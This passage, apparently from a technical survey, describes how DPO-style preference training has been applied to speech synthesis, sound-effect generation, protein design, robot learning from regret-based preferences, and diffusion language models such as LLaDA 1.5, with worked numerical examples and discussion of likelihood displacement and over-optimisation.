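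Vu and colleagues also measured likelihood displacement directly. At β = 0.1, DPO lowered the log-probability of the real recordings by an average of 0.35 per token and made none of them more likely. APO-Zero and NCA, two of the pointwise losses from the earlier comparison, made at least 96% of the recordings more likely and kept the error rate just below its starting level. That contrast suggests displacement caused the damage, but with other models and data, speech sometimes became clearer as the recordings became less likely, or less clear as they became more likely.

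Preference pairs for recent speech systems more often come from the systems' own samples. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a model that generates tokens for the content and uses a flow for the acoustic detail. Its developers ranked samples by word errors, voice similarity, loudness and other automatic judgements. They then trained the model on the sum of an ordinary DPO loss for the tokens (β = 0.1) and a flow version of the loss for the acoustic detail (β = 0.5). They stopped after one pass because longer training on synthetic data made the speech more robotic, which looks like over-optimisation.

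ZONOS3-Mini's training used DPO more narrowly, to keep the model from ending too early or continuing after the text. The *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring 11 candidates per prompt with a speech recogniser and a voice-similarity model. A GRPO stage then optimised those two scores directly, so the recipe resembles language-model recipes that run DPO before reinforcement learning.

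DPO can also make speech more expressive without the harm to pronunciation that SFT can cause. In *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), SFT on speech from a Gemini model raised the emotion score from 65.2 to 82.3 but lowered the score for difficult pronunciation from 65.3 to 53.3. DPO reached 81.4 for emotion and raised the pronunciation score to 69.1.

A speech model trained on automatic scores could learn to produce noise that happens to score well. *Align-SLM* (2024) describes a test for this in a model that continues spoken passages. After training, a separate model that predicts listeners' ratings sometimes gave the audio higher scores than before, and human listeners found the continuations more meaningful.

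### Sound effects from a flow model

TangoFlux generates up to 30 seconds of sound from a text description, such as "birds chirping during a thunderstorm". Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024) trained it with the flow version of DPO from the previous section, plus a supervised loss on the preferred clip. In each of five rounds, the model generated five clips for each of 20,000 prompts. The clips with the highest and lowest scores from CLAP, a model that measures how well a sound matches a text, became the preferred and rejected clips for each prompt.

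This training raised the CLAP score on test prompts from 0.431 to 0.480. The Fréchet distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated sounds are from those of real ones, fell from 80.2 to 75.1. The final scores came from a different version of CLAP than the one used to choose the pairs, but the two probably share some errors. Listeners ranked TangoFlux first among four systems for both sound quality and match to the prompt. The listening test did not include TangoFlux before preference training, so we can't tell from it how much DPO contributed.

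Two familiar failures appeared, displacement and over-optimisation. The model's errors rose on both preferred and rejected clips, and the supervised loss slowed this rise without stopping it. Scores still improved, so some displacement was harmless. Over-optimisation did lower scores. When Hung and colleagues reused the first round's pairs instead of generating new ones, the CLAP score fell after the second round and ended below its first-round level. With new pairs, it rose until the fourth round.

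### Proteins and laboratory measurements

A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 standard kinds, so a language model can generate one as it would a sentence. Inverse-folding models generate chains intended to fold into a given three-dimensional shape. They learn from natural proteins, which evolution did not select for stability alone. Laboratory measurements of stability can provide the preference data for training these models to favour more stable proteins.

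*Aligning protein generative models with experimental fitness via Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced ProteinDPO, which trains a protein generative model to prefer the more stable of two sequences. A weighted form of ProteinDPO uses the measured values as well as their order. According to *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO*, the trained model predicted stability about as well as models built for that task. It consistently did better than both the original model and a version with ordinary fine-tuning.

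Each measured sequence can be compared with every other, so n sequences give n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for 1,000 sequences. *Conditioning Protein Language Models Using High-Throughput Sequence-Fitness Data Collection* describes applying DPO to data from one enzyme family with over 100,000 measured sequences, enough for about 5 billion pairs.

Ferragu, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *g-DPO*, reduce the number of preference pairs by grouping similar sequences and dropping redundant pairs. They also share probability calculations within groups. On three protein engineering tasks, *g-DPO* reports no statistically significant difference from standard DPO in computer predictions or laboratory tests, and training converged at least 1.8 times as fast. The laboratory tests support the shortcut, but the comparison with standard DPO doesn't show how much either method improved the proteins.

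*Aligning Protein Language Models to Stability Preferences using 1M+ Experimental Mutant Effects* applies DPO to ESM2, using over a million measurements from 1,000 protein domains. Larger protein models had been getting worse at predicting the effects of mutations, but after DPO their predictions kept improving with size. ESM2 predicts hidden amino acids instead of generating a sequence in order, so a sequence's log-probability can't be computed as an exact sum and an approximate score is used instead.

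Other researchers use a model's predictions instead of laboratory measurements. In *Protein Inverse Folding From Structure Feedback*, a folding model predicts the shape of each candidate sequence, and DPO favours the candidate whose predicted shape is closer to the target. The average TM-score, which measures similarity between two shapes and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.77 to 0.81. If the final test also uses shapes predicted by a folding model, part of the gain could come from sequences that exploit that model's errors. In *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization*, Yang, Chu and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that most earlier studies of steering protein models optimised substitute rewards, needed large amounts of labelled data, or both.

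None of these protein results shows whether likelihood displacement occurs, because they cover predictions and finished sequences but not changes in the probabilities of the preferred sequences. Displacement could be harmful here, since most random chains of amino acids don't fold into a stable shape. If the log-probability of the best measured sequences fell during training, that would be a good reason to test new designs in the laboratory before training further.

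### Robots: regret instead of summed reward

People who judge robots often compare short segments of behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that they prefer the segment with less regret. In the notation of the token-level derivation, the regret of an action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is how far it falls short of the best possible action.

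Suppose a robot's gripper is four steps from a drawer handle and loses 1 point for every step until it arrives. Its best possible total is −4. If it first steps away from the handle, it loses 1 point and still has five steps to go, so its best possible total becomes −6 and the regret of that step is 2. A second step away also has a regret of 2.

| Segment | Total reward | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
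| Two steps towards the handle | −2 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | 4 |

Under the summed-reward model, people choose between these segments at random, while under the regret model they choose the first with probability σ(4), or 98%. The difference comes from where the segments end. With no discounting and a predictable environment, the negative of total regret equals the total reward plus the value of the final state minus the value of the starting state. For the second segment this is −2 − 6 + 4 = −4. Two complete answers to the same prompt start from the same state and have no value left at the end, so both models predict the same preferences between them.

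Regret also leads to a simple loss. If the objective includes a bonus for random behaviour, weighted by α, the optimal policy satisfies α · log π*(a | s) = −regret. Putting the policy in training in place of π* gives

−log σ(α · Σ log π(a⁺ | s⁺) − α · Σ log π(a⁻ | s⁻))

where + marks the preferred segment and − the rejected one. (The full version gives later steps less weight.) If the policy gives the two preferred actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and the two rejected ones 0.3 and 0.2, the products are 0.20 and 0.06. At α = 1 the predicted preference is 0.20 / 0.26 = 77%, and the loss is 0.26. Training needs no reward model or value function. DPO is a special case in which each segment is one action long and both start in the same state.

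Hejna and colleagues tested this loss on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. They compared it mainly with P-IQL, which learns a reward model and then uses offline reinforcement learning. When the policies received object positions as numbers and each segment appeared in only one comparison, contrastive preference learning beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images, it did about as well as P-IQL on most tasks but took 10.2 hours to train instead of 16.5.

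The preference labels came from a fully trained policy's own regret estimates, so they fit the assumption being tested. Results were more mixed with real human preferences on simulated walking and hopping, where each task had only 100 or 500 comparisons. Higher scores are better. Preference Transformer is another method that learns a reward model first.

| Task and data | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
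|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, expert data | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walking, replay data | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopping, expert data | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopping, replay data | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

To explain the poor result on walking, the researchers point out that a single person labelled the data using rules planned in advance, which may not match regret. Later work, including *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), still builds on the regret model.

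Hejna and colleagues also found that the loss can leave the probabilities of actions outside the data undetermined, as DPO's loss does for answers. To remedy this, they multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number between 0 and 1, so that raising the probability of both segments equally lowers the loss. This should also discourage likelihood displacement, although success rates alone aren't enough to confirm it. Nor are they enough to rule out over-optimisation, because the reported figures for the robot arm come from the best stretch of each training run, which would hide a later decline.

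Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Models that output actions as tokens provide the log-probabilities this loss needs, but models that generate actions with a flow need a substitute for them, as image models do. The image-based policies in these experiments had only about 2 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence about vision-language-action models, which are much larger.

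### Diffusion language models

LLaDA is an 8-billion-parameter language model that starts from a fully masked answer and fills in the tokens over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Its log-probability for a finished answer has no simple exact formula, so *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the evidence lower bound (ELBO) instead. The ELBO is estimated by hiding a random share of the answer's tokens, adding up the log-probabilities the model gives the hidden ones, and scaling the total up to the full answer. If half the tokens are hidden and their log-probabilities add up to −50, the estimate is −100.

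Four such estimates replace the four log-probabilities in the DPO loss. The estimates of the bound are correct on average, and so is the margin calculated from them, but the resulting loss is biased. Suppose the true margin is 2, and random masking makes the estimate 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The true loss is 0.127, while the average of the two estimated losses is (0.693 + 0.018) / 2 = 0.356. The average weight on the pair rises from 0.12 to 0.26, so training keeps updating the model on a pair that should have little effect. Zhu and colleagues prove that the bias in the loss can't exceed the average standard deviation of the estimated margin.

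They reduce the noise in three ways:

- **More masks.** Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n. They use eight.
- **A different share each time.** Hiding four different shares of the tokens once each works better than hiding the same share four times, because the share itself is a source of noise.
- **Shared masks.** The policy and the reference model see the same masked answer, so most of the noise cancels in the log-ratio. If each estimate has a variance of 100 and their correlation is 0.99, the variance of the difference is 2 instead of 200.

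The next table shows the effect of each choice on the variance of the margin and on three benchmarks.

| Masks per answer | Shared with reference model | Variance of margin | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4, same share hidden | Yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4, different shares | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
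| 4, different shares | No | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |
| 8, different shares | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |

Going from one mask to eight accounts for 3.2 of the 4.7 points gained on GSM8K. But noise explains less than the theory might suggest. Without shared masks, the variance was about 1,000 times higher, yet the GSM8K score fell by only 0.8 points and the Arena-Hard score was the highest. Sharing masks is still a sensible default, since it needs no extra computation and helped with programming. Using eight masks requires about eight times as much computation as using one, and the full run took 405 H100 GPU-hours.

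The final model, LLaDA 1.5, trained for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs. It improved from 62.2 to 66.2 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only from 42.2 to 42.6 on MATH. There was no comparison with SFT on the preferred answers, some of which came from stronger models, so part of the gain might have come from imitating those answers.

The MMLU-Pro score fell from 37.0 to 35.7, which Zhu and colleagues tentatively attribute to a loss of basic ability during preference training. Benchmark scores don't measure whether the preferred answers became less likely, though the same ELBO estimates could track this during training. Zhu and colleagues trained for one pass with one value of β, so it is also unclear when over-optimisation would begin.
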